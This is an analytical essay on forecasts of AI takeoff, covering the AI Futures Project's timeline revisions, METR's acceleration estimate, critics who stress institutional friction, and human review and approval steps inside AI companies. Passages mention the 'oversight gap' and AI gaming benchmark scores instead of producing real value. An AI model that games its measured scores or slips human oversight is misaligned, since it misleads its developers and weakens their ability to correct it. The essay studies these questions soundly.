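The two-year change has two causes. The old model left out diminishing returns, which is equivalent to setting β to zero in the Jones equation, so an AI system that doubled research effort would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software. The old model also overestimated AI systems that were only partway to the milestone, partly because of a programming error.

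Most of the lengthening therefore came from thinking harder about the model, and the group writes that new evidence about AI mattered less. Hardly any of the lengthening concerned institutions, since diminishing returns and scarce computing for experiments are technical limits. Slower growth in computing and staff comes closest to institutional friction, because it reflects investors' budgets and the difficulty of recruiting as well as the capacity of chip factories.

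Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) separately checked the scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that AI 2027 placed within 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The aggregate figure combines very different predictions, so it can't show which part of the scenario was too fast.

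### The shorter forecasts of 2026

By April the group was moving its dates earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's time horizon was growing faster than they had assumed, so they shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. This kind of forecast also depends on a judgement about how long a task AI must handle reliably to automate coding. Kokotajlo lowered his threshold from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

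In August the group made two changes to the simulation model that are relevant to friction. It added the time needed to train a new AI model before a better algorithm takes effect. This delay is close to Ord's generation time, and including it made very fast takeoffs less likely. The group also settled that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Until then, it had been unclear about whether the dates allowed for governments slowing development.

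METR's assessment of Anthropic then led to a much larger revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. (Adding the contributions to the acceleration, instead of multiplying them, gives the 1.8 mentioned earlier.) Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, with Kokotajlo's values, had given less than a 4% chance of AI raising the pace that much by November 2026.

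In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster in the group, had given even odds of a SAR before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

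| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Apply a simple model by Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
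| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations that match a 1.7-fold pace in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation includes uncertainty in the parameters. For uplift per ECI point, the date is December if the staff reports are accurate and July if AI gave no real help until a year ago. This method estimates the number missing from Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, using the acceleration and staff reports rather than a direct test.

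The earliest date comes from filtering simulations from the AI Futures Model. If under 4% of 10,000 simulations with Kokotajlo's values reached a 1.7-fold pace by November, fewer than 400 would remain. Those simulations are also unusual in other ways. In the median one, AI's research taste already matched a typical researcher's by September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold pace in May, the predicted date moved later, because this kept only simulations with slower growth.

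The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them rely on Anthropic's benchmark scores, its staff's reports or METR's judgement of the company. An error in one source could therefore shift several dates together. The filter also uses a fixed value of 1.7, although METR's range for the overall pace is 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI would account for only about a 1.2-fold speedup, leaving little for the old model to explain.

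#### Objections to the November update

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the evidence is only about automating AI research. Many people with later forecasts accept that AI may soon automate research but doubt that a SAR would quickly become a TED-AI, because AI would still need data that a laboratory can't generate by itself, from medicine, law, management and other work. METR's assessment of Anthropic contains no evidence about that step. A forecaster can therefore accept the revised date for a SAR without changing the estimated time from SAR to TED-AI.

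The SAR date also depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing for training but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing for experiments. If that computing had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone could have raised the overall pace 1.24-fold.

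Tadepalli also distrusts the reported labour uplift. A sevenfold speed-up of each researcher would imply that Anthropic would sooner lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing, to keep current models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a labour uplift of about 1.3 and an overall pace of about 1.1. The full uplift is higher, as Tadepalli also expects, because the comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

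Multiplying Tadepalli's two effects gives a pace of about 1.4, which is below METR's central estimate of two but within its range. The objection therefore makes a smaller AI contribution quite possible, though it doesn't show that the acceleration is an illusion. If AI does contribute less, the February 2027 date has little support.

Others agree with the direction of the revision but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 not far below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

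### METR's forecasting pilot

A small survey helps show where people disagree about friction. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. The respondents were eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with strong records on other subjects.

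The test is demanding because it triples an exponential rate. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year in the earlier period, it would now have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years. Both groups thought that physical computing was unlikely to accelerate much. If computing and software had contributed equally to the earlier progress, and computing kept its earlier pace, software would have to advance five times as fast.

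The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI could outperform people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Supposing that AI did well on day-long research tasks made little difference to the forecasts, since many participants already expected it to do this well by 2027.

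The groups disagreed much more about the effects on the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that a threefold or tenfold acceleration had happened. The superforecasters pointed to technical and physical barriers and to people intervening. Their doubts were therefore mostly about impact takeoff, where institutions have the most opportunity to cause delay.

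The exact percentages mean little because there were only 18 participants, and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The experts were also not a representative sample. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled doesn't settle the question, because it covers only one company and uses a more recent, faster period as its baseline.

### Friction in the forecasting errors

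This record is weak evidence about how well the forecasters judged institutional friction. AI 2027 was too fast and the December 2025 model was apparently too slow, but between the two, the forecasters changed their treatment of technical limits far more than their treatment of institutions. The December model added diminishing returns and scarce computing for experiments, both of which belong in a model of research. If it was too slow, the likelier faults are in other quantities, such as how quickly AI learns to code or acquires research taste. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion.

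The record is more useful as a warning against general allowances for delay. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, more than a year later than the model's, because the model might have unknown faults. Lifland was glad of that adjustment when the next model gave a later date. Lifland made a similar adjustment for similar reasons in December 2025, but the revisions of 2026 moved the date earlier. Within 20 months, the same kind of adjustment had looked right once and wrong once, although both judgements compare one forecast with another because the milestone had not yet been reached. Forecasters could at least check an allowance for a specific obstacle, such as three months of safety testing for each AI model.

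Forecasters outside the group mostly underestimated the speed of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but their six-month predictions would have held up well if read as six to 18 months. This is evidence against adding long delays to capability forecasts without a specific reason, but much weaker evidence about delays in hospitals, courts or power stations.

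A forecast that extends a trend also already includes some friction. Anthropic's researchers had to wait for chips, attend meetings and pass internal reviews while the benchmark scores were rising, so the trend reflects those delays, and subtracting them would count them twice. A forecaster should add friction only if it will grow relative to the pace of research, as it would if AI produced ideas ten times as fast and the same few people still had to approve them.

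The AI Futures Model is the most suitable of the three for studying the months between automated coding and superintelligence at one developer, provided that the forecaster adds company rules and reviews. *GATE* is the better starting point for questions about growth, investment and how customers affect the supply of chips. Davidson's model is now mainly of historical interest, but its list of what it leaves out is still a good checklist. The table lists the frictions in each model, and the *GATE* column is based on the paper's abstract.

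| Friction | Davidson's model (2023) | *GATE* (2025) | AI Futures Model (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before firms use new AI | Omitted, then allowed for by hand | Not named | Omitted, as the wider economy is outside the model |
| Delay before better AI helps with research | Omitted, but expected to be short | Not named | Training time only, since August 2026 |
| Time for workers to move to new tasks | Omitted | Not named | Omitted; staff numbers follow a projection |
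| Difficulty of expanding investment quickly | Growth rates and caps chosen in advance | Adjustment costs | Part of a fixed projection of computing power |
| Time to bring better chips into production | Included as a delay | Not named separately | Part of the same projection |
| Time to collect data | Omitted | Not named | Data assumed to keep pace with algorithms |
| Deliberate slowdown by companies or governments | Omitted, even from the adjustment by hand | Users can try policy interventions | Excluded by assumption |

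## Judging the argument that frictions are neglected

The modellers' own revisions have mostly concerned technical limits. Many critics of fast forecasts think the bigger omission is the slowness of people and institutions. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Progress depends on steps that people and institutions control.
2. Those steps do not speed up as AI improves.
3. Forecasting models leave those steps out.
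4. Therefore, the forecasts are too fast.

"Progress" here can mean growth in AI's capabilities or in its impact. Slow adoption by customers is a reason to expect a slow impact takeoff, but it slows capability takeoff only if AI companies need something from those customers, such as revenue or data.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the fast view into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly speed it up, the resulting systems will quickly surpass people at nearly every cognitive task, and the world will change radically soon afterwards. The critics attack different claims, and some could accept the first but reject the third.

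### Slow adoption in the wider economy

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, argues that other parts of the economy won't keep pace with AI. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs will depend on how many the US regulator can approve. Progress could also be limited by energy, or by the patience of employees who hate AI. Cowen is writing about impact takeoff, and his argument doesn't depend on pessimism about what AI models can do.

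Cowen also applies the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the productivity of a team. Once people are the worst performers, a smarter AI model adds little to what people and AI produce together. Cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a growing share of the economy, also slows growth. If AI makes software ten times cheaper and people don't buy ten times as much of it, software's share of spending shrinks while the share going to schools and government services grows. Further improvements in software then add less to GDP.

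Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, and he gave much the same figure, a rise from about 2% to 2.5%, in a talk posted as *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). He expects compounding to make the world very different within a few decades. But an extra half point a year would make the economy only about 16% larger after 30 years than it would be without AI. Either GDP doesn't capture most of the difference, or the guess is too low for the world Cowen describes.

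In *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), Cowen adds that stronger AI makes the other shortages matter more. This applies Amdahl's law to the economy, and it is sound as long as AI can't help with the shortages, but sometimes it can. Suppose hospitals can test 100 drug candidates a year and ten of them work. If AI supplied ten times as many candidates, hospitals could still test only 100, and would still find ten drugs. But if AI picked better candidates, so that 30 of the 100 worked, the number of drugs would triple with the same hospitals and regulator.

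The O-ring model also creates a difficulty for Cowen's argument. If one weak performer drags down a whole team, firms gain most by putting their strongest performers together. Where AIs are the strongest performers, firms therefore have a reason to build teams made up entirely of AIs.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, people's decisions to use those products, and the changes in organisations, laws and norms that widespread use requires. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect transformative effects to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that they would expect this even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. They point to air traffic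 control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis almost tautological, and it is hard to deny that most benefits of AI arrive only when people use it. But the same stages would exist if each one took three months. Their estimate of decades comes from the history of other technologies and from an expectation that people will keep supervising AI. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* reduces their essay to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the historical pattern, and a choice by people to keep themselves in the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that choice as well as predict it, so a forecaster should estimate separately how likely companies are to make it.

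Newman describes two replies that believers in fast change might give. AI might adapt to existing jobs, so that firms wouldn't have to reorganise. Or start-ups, lightly regulated countries or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might out-compete cautious incumbents. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* responds that finding a way around a bottleneck is itself slow. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies got around Western ones by inventing much cheaper manufacturing methods, but this took years of trial and error and dealings with regulators. A new AI-run firm has no old software or resentful staff, but it still needs licences and customers. Such a firm could probably displace a software company much sooner than a hospital.

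One forecaster's record fits the distinction between capability and impact. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of AI 2027, forecast AI technology up to 2026 very accurately. His predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. This single case suggests that social effects are hard to predict, but it doesn't show that they are slow.

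### Whether AI can learn enough inside a laboratory

Newman's title contrasts progress in the laboratory with change in the world, but slow adoption also slows laboratory progress unless AI can keep improving without real-world use. Newman gives an example of each case. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo has spent many years developing its driverless cars because each stage needs road trials. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI in many fields to develop like driverless cars, with each round of improvement having to wait until people have used the previous version.

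In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) develops this into an argument about capability takeoff. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the data it needs to practise most kinds of work. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, which is programmers' finished work, but its material on negotiation or running a company is mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on such material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

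Reed considers three ways around the problem:

- **Learning from fewer examples.** This doesn't help where no relevant data exist.
- **Simulation.** A company can't simulate customers' preferences that nobody knows until the customers make their choices. Simulated success can also mislead. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.
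- **Learning on the job.** AI researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell which learning method works best.

Reed argues that companies have so far added many skills piecemeal. At Mechanize, which builds training environments, one engineer spends about a week on each failure found in a leading model.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, responds to similar objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He argues that AI researchers can measure a model's general learning ability without having it practise every job. They can test how well it predicts unseen text, how fast it masters a new video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Better learning methods also tend to work on other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, to improve translation,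 but it also worked for writing and images.

Patel also commissioned a study of pretraining between 2019 and 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Automated researchers could do the same work without customers, so the finding supports Reed less than it seems to.

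Patel's reply is convincing for the skills that AI research requires, because an AI company has its own code and experiments and a fairly clear measure of success. The reply is weaker for other work, because the transformer spread to fields that had plentiful data of their own. Reed and Patel disagree mainly about whether a system that quickly learns new games would also quickly learn to run a factory, which is still an open question.

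Reed's objection therefore affects the forecast time between a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), but hardly affects the forecast date of SAR itself. This is because TED-AI by definition must match top experts in management and law as well as research. Tadepalli's objection to the AI Futures Project's November forecast concerns the same period.

Even if Reed is right, the gap need not last decades. A thousand copies of a system working in a thousand firms would gather a thousand years of experience in one year, if the firms allowed the developer to pool it. AI companies could also enter industries themselves, as Reed suggests, and collect the data directly. Some lessons would still take years however many copies were running, such as whether a three-year business plan works.

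### Friction that grows with speed

In Cowen's account, institutions stay slow, whereas Leicht expects them to get slower as AI speeds up, and so calls AI progress "homeostatic", or self-regulating. The effect he describes comes from competition for chips, public backlash, and the strain on a company that has to serve a sudden crowd of customers while doing research. Leicht comes closest to defending the whole argument, including the premise about models, since he wishes more forecasts took this effect into account.

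Because chip factories and power supplies take years to build, decisions made around 2025 largely fix how many chips companies will have in 2027. A developer with 100 units of computing might use half for research and half for customers. If its total grows to 200 units in a year but customers need three times as much, serving them all takes 150 units and leaves research with the same 50. More efficient models would ease the shortage, but Leicht expects customers with important work to insist on the best model available. An agent that can work for twice as long and gets twice as much use needs four times the computing.

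A developer can avoid this squeeze by raising prices or turning customers away. Leicht replies that investors will want to see AI succeed with customers before they pay for ever larger data centres. That is plausible over several years, but a developer that expected a software intelligence explosion within months could accept a bad year with customers.

Leicht compares public reactions to the automation of weaving and farming. Weaving machines spread suddenly and provoked violent uprisings, whereas farm work disappeared slowly enough for people to move to cities and find other jobs. Faster AI progress would resemble the automation of weaving, so governments would be more likely to step in. But people react to what they can see, and an acceleration inside a company might be nearly over before voters noticed its effects.

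The evidence so far doesn't show AI progress regulating itself. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that in November the company was preparing to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Commercial success on that scale should have brought plenty of the strain that Leicht describes. Perhaps Anthropic would have progressed even faster without that strain, or the backlash has yet to arrive, but any slowing effect was weaker than the forces speeding progress up.

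Leicht concedes that the theory may not persuade readers who expect a software-driven explosion. He thinks a likely reason he could be wrong is that AI itself eases the bottlenecks, for instance by improving chip manufacturing or helping governments manage the transition.

### A feedback loop that may be too weak

The technologist Ramez Naam concludes that forecasts are too fast, but his argument does not rely on institutional friction. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026) estimates that the research feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This is more pessimistic than the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the research effort gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is more than half of what a self-sustaining loop requires.

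Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons: AI could automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability would speed up research by less than the one before, and further acceleration would take exponentially more money and computing. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but given METR's estimate for Anthropic, published six weeks later, that reason no longer holds for at least one leading company. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last, as one would expect if Naam's other reasons were right.

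In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that running huge numbers of agents in parallel would greatly increase what AI can do. The Jones equation already accounts for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, so someone who accepts Naam's case should lower the returns to research in the model. Adding a separate delay for friction would count the same problem twice.

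Naam's argument does make institutions more important in another way. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone from one that also needs AI to improve chip technology and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well. If software alone is too weak, rapid capability growth has to come from better chips or more of them, and the need for factories, investors and permits can delay it.

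### Which premises hold for each kind of takeoff

People control steps in AI research such as choosing goals, allocating chips and approving large training runs. Narayanan expects them to keep this control even when AI can do every task that people know how to specify. In a September 2026 note on Anthropic's automation figures, he argued that people would keep the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential. He pointed to software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code. They release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

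That precedent is a good reason to distrust figures for automated tasks, but it may no longer hold for AI research. METR estimates how fast the models improve, which is closer to an outcome than lines of code or releases, although the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Leading AI companies also have unusually strong reasons to remove delays. The introduction to Naam's essay quotes a social media post reporting that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company's top priority is AI that does AI research, ahead of models that sell. Interconnects counts only two or three laboratories with the best models, so a few managers in each can change how research works.

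A company that wants to move fast might still keep a human approval step on purpose, so a forecaster can't assume that better AI will remove it. In the same note, Narayanan quotes OpenAI as opposing fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe.

Takeoff may be fast even if one step never speeds up. Suppose each round of AI improvement takes six months, with five months of work that AI can speed up and one month of human decisions. If AI cut the five months to almost nothing, a round would take about a month, and a company could complete 12 rounds a year instead of two. If each round still doubled efficiency, the yearly gain would rise from fourfold to about 4,000-fold. That figure would be lower if new ideas became harder to find, and the month of human decisions would rule out the infinite growth that Ord discusses, but capability takeoff could still be extremely fast.

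By contrast, a drug that needs two years of laboratory research and eight years of trials and approvals would still take eight years if AI reduced the research time to zero. The premise that slow steps stay slow is therefore much more damaging to fast forecasts of impact, because outside AI companies those steps often take up most of the time.

The premise that models leave out friction is only partly true. Davidson manually adjusted for slow adoption, *GATE* includes adjustment costs, and forecasts that extend past trends already include past friction. The AI Futures Project intentionally leaves out deliberate slowdowns, so its dates are too early if governments slow AI down, but the group set out to forecast progress without such slowdowns.

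The general argument therefore fails for capability takeoff. Reed's doubt about skills that AI can't practise in a laboratory still stands, as does the dependence on chips and money if the software loop is weak. For impact takeoff, the first two premises are strong, at least for physical, regulated or safety-critical work. They justify moving a forecast later but don't establish how much later. Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point and Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades are both broad judgements.

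Narayanan's position has become more conditional. The 2025 guide applied the framework even to a world with self-improving AI, on the grounds that the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) describes the framework as correct unless and until some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He still doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone who expects self-improvement soon could agree with him on both points and still forecast a fast capability takeoff.

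### Evidence that would count against each side

According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has agreed that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. It is debatable whether the agents of late 2026 pass this test, and even Patel complains that GPT-6 can't edit his videos. The test is also odd for a theory that allows for rapid gains in capability. It would be more informative to measure how quickly cautious institutions adopt such an assistant.

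Patel offers a clearer test of the fast view. He expects that once AI is good enough at AI research, one year will bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. The table adds observations that each side would find hard to reconcile with its view.

| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI adds about half a point to growth (Cowen) | Growth in a large, rich economy stays above 4% for several years, beyond what data centre construction explains |
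| Transformative effects take decades (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Hospitals or airlines hand a safety-critical job to a new AI system within two years of its invention |
| Faster progress creates enough friction to rein itself in (Leicht) | Developers' use of computing for research and their pace keep rising through a surge in customers and political opposition |
| General skill requires deployment (Reed) | A system trained without customers' data outperforms experts in its first months of running real businesses |
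| The research loop is far too weak (Naam) | Randomised trials show that each new ECI point adds more than 15% to research effort, and returns to research have not fallen |
| Automated research brings a fast capability takeoff (Patel, the AI Futures Project) | AI does nearly all research tasks at a leading company for a year, and its models improve little faster than before |
| The world changes soon after superintelligence arrives (the fast view in Williams) | AI surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks for five years while growth and physical technology stay near their old trends |

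Most of these observations need AI more capable than today's, or years of economic data, but the randomised trials that would test Naam's claim could begin now if an AI company agreed to run them.

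## Modelling frictions inside AI companies

Friction in the short loop, in which a company uses each new model for its own research, comes mostly from inside the company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

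### Steps that stay at human speed

A forecaster modelling these steps needs to know how long each one takes, but companies publish little about this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that companies could track, including surveys of AI's part in major decisions and software that logs how researchers spend their time. The table matches some of these indicators to the steps and adds others, such as waiting times, that companies could take from their own records.

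| Step | Main form of friction | Records that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing research directions | Limit on speed: senior staff can weigh only so many proposals | Number of proposals awaiting a decision; surveys of AI's part in major decisions |
| Sharing out computing power | Delay: teams wait while managers settle competing claims | Time from request to allocation; division of computing among activities |
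| Reviewing AI-written work | Limit on speed: people can read only so much a day | Hours spent on review; share of faulty work at each level of review |
| Checking that a result is real | Added cost: repeat runs use staff time and chips | Computing spent on repeats; share of gains that survive them |
| Approving a training run or a release | Delay, with some chance of refusal | Dates of requests and decisions; list of actions AI may take without approval |

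OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share in August 2026. This fits the company's account that people choose the directions, but it's weak evidence, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code needed to carry it out. A page of AI advice could shape months of research. Asking the people behind each major decision what AI contributed would be more informative.

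Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a researcher who spends months refining an idea, recruiting colleagues and persuading managers to provide computing power. It predicts that this last step, which involves bureaucracy and office politics, will be much harder to automate than coding. AI may lengthen the queue for computing power, since each researcher will have more ideas ready to test on the same chips. But a company could shorten the queue quickly by giving every team a fixed computing budget, so forecasters shouldn't assume today's waiting times will last.

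Review is under more obvious strain. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. A researcher who spent half of each day on review would have just under ten minutes to check each hour of agent work.

Suppose a team can review 800 changes a day at a certain level of care, and 1% of the changes it approves have a serious fault. If agents start producing 1,600 changes a day, the team can either leave half of them waiting or spend half as long on each. If the quicker review lets through three times as many faults per change, the number of faults rises from eight a day to 48. The team keeps up with the agents, but someone has to find and repair the extra faults later.

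### Uneven automation

The amount of human time research needs depends on how often AI can finish a task alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks from the company's researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

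These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so agents might do worse on the rest. Projects also usually need many tasks. Suppose a project needs five in a row, and success on one doesn't affect the next. Agents with a 46% chance of success on each task would finish the project alone only 2% of the time. At 79% per task they would finish 31% of such projects, and at 95% they would finish 77%. People could therefore remain involved in nearly every project for some time, and then drop out of most projects fairly quickly.

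A low success rate can also make it pointless to use an agent at all. If a person has to check the agent's work and redo every failed task, delegation saves that person time only if:

time to check < success rate × time to do the task by hand

For a three-hour task that takes an hour to check, an agent with a 79% success rate saves the person about 80 minutes on average. The saving falls to about 23 minutes at a 46% success rate, and at 25% the person loses 15 minutes. This calculation understates the benefit of agents whose failed attempts contain useful work, but it shows why faster checking can matter as much as a more capable agent.

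The same models look less capable in Epoch AI's test of real work. In the first round, Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Hong (2026) reports the November results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A forecaster who converts ECI points into research help should therefore expect large errors for individual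 models.

The models' weaknesses in Epoch's research tasks are particularly relevant to friction. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make them poor replacements for human reviewers. However, this evidence is limited because there were only 11 tasks and Epoch is a research group, not an AI developer.

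### Why people may keep work that AI could do

Even within one company, some people use AI far more than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, while the heaviest users used as much as $23,000. Some of this gap reflects different jobs, since OpenAI counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers. But part of it probably comes from habit and the effort of reorganising work around agents. This friction may not last long, because the median was only about $600 a day in mid-August.

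A company may also keep people involved because it needs them to notice when something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves the "oversight gap". Automation frees researchers to do more checking, but it also produces more work to check. People who no longer write code may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors in it. A company that worried about this might still have people do some of the research, even when AI could do it more cheaply.

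Automating more tasks may also yield less progress than expected. Narayanan warns that when all researchers use similar AI models, their ideas become more alike, so each person can produce more while the field as a whole gains little. In the Jones equation, this duplication would mean a lower λ. Narayanan suspects it is too early to tell whether this is happening at AI companies. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on intelligence explosions that no one has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

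### Bodkin's model of research judgement

Ron Bodkin, an independent researcher who posts on LessWrong as ronbodkin, published a model in November 2026 that treats one hard-to-automate skill separately. It adapts the AI Futures Project's November forecast and divides AI research into three steps:

1. Researchers test ideas in small experiments, and their judgement determines how good the experiments are.
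2. The company tries the best result at full scale. "Transfer" is the share of the small-scale gain that still shows up in the measurements.
3. The measured gain produces some amount of real value, such as a better or more innovative model. "Validity" is how well the measurement predicts that value.

Suppose a change improves a small model's score by 10%. If 60% of that improvement transfers to a large model, the large model's score improves by 6%, and if half of that reflects real value, the true gain is 3%. An AI system that became perfect at choosing ideas that work at scale could raise the true gain to 5%. Raising it further would require higher validity (the share of the improvement that reflects real value) or better small experiments.

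AI can practise one of the two kinds of judgement more easily than the other. A company learns whether an idea works at scale as soon as the large run finishes, so AI gets clear feedback. It is much harder to learn whether a model with a higher score is more useful, because AI can game the score and the real test happens outside the laboratory. Bodkin therefore assumes that AI's judgement of transfer improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as research taste does in the AI Futures Model, while its judgement of validity improves by only half a standard deviation.

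With that assumption, the model predicts Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in February 2029. If validity also improves by three standard deviations a year, the predicted date is June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. At the slower rate, AI needs six years of progress, rather than one, to gain three standard deviations in validity. Poor judgement also slows other progress, because the company picks more changes that raise scores without making its AI better at research. The slower rate still delays TED-AI by only 20 months because gains compound, so each calendar year eventually brings more than a year of progress at the 2025 pace.

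Most of this delay comes from a technical bottleneck. Friction enters through the researchers' time, which the model divides among implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing agents. AI frees the hours people spent on implementation, but the extra experiments need judging and the extra agents need overseeing. A forecaster who adopts the slow rate for validity and then adds a separate delay for checking whether results are real risks double-counting, because the model already includes some of that delay.

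#### Whether AI's judgement really lags

Some evidence supports the distinction between transfer and validity. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. AI does much worse when no benchmark can determine the answer. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The paper estimated that human experts would get 77% right, while the models got between 41% and 60%. Only Claude Fable 5 did better than chance, by a narrow margin.

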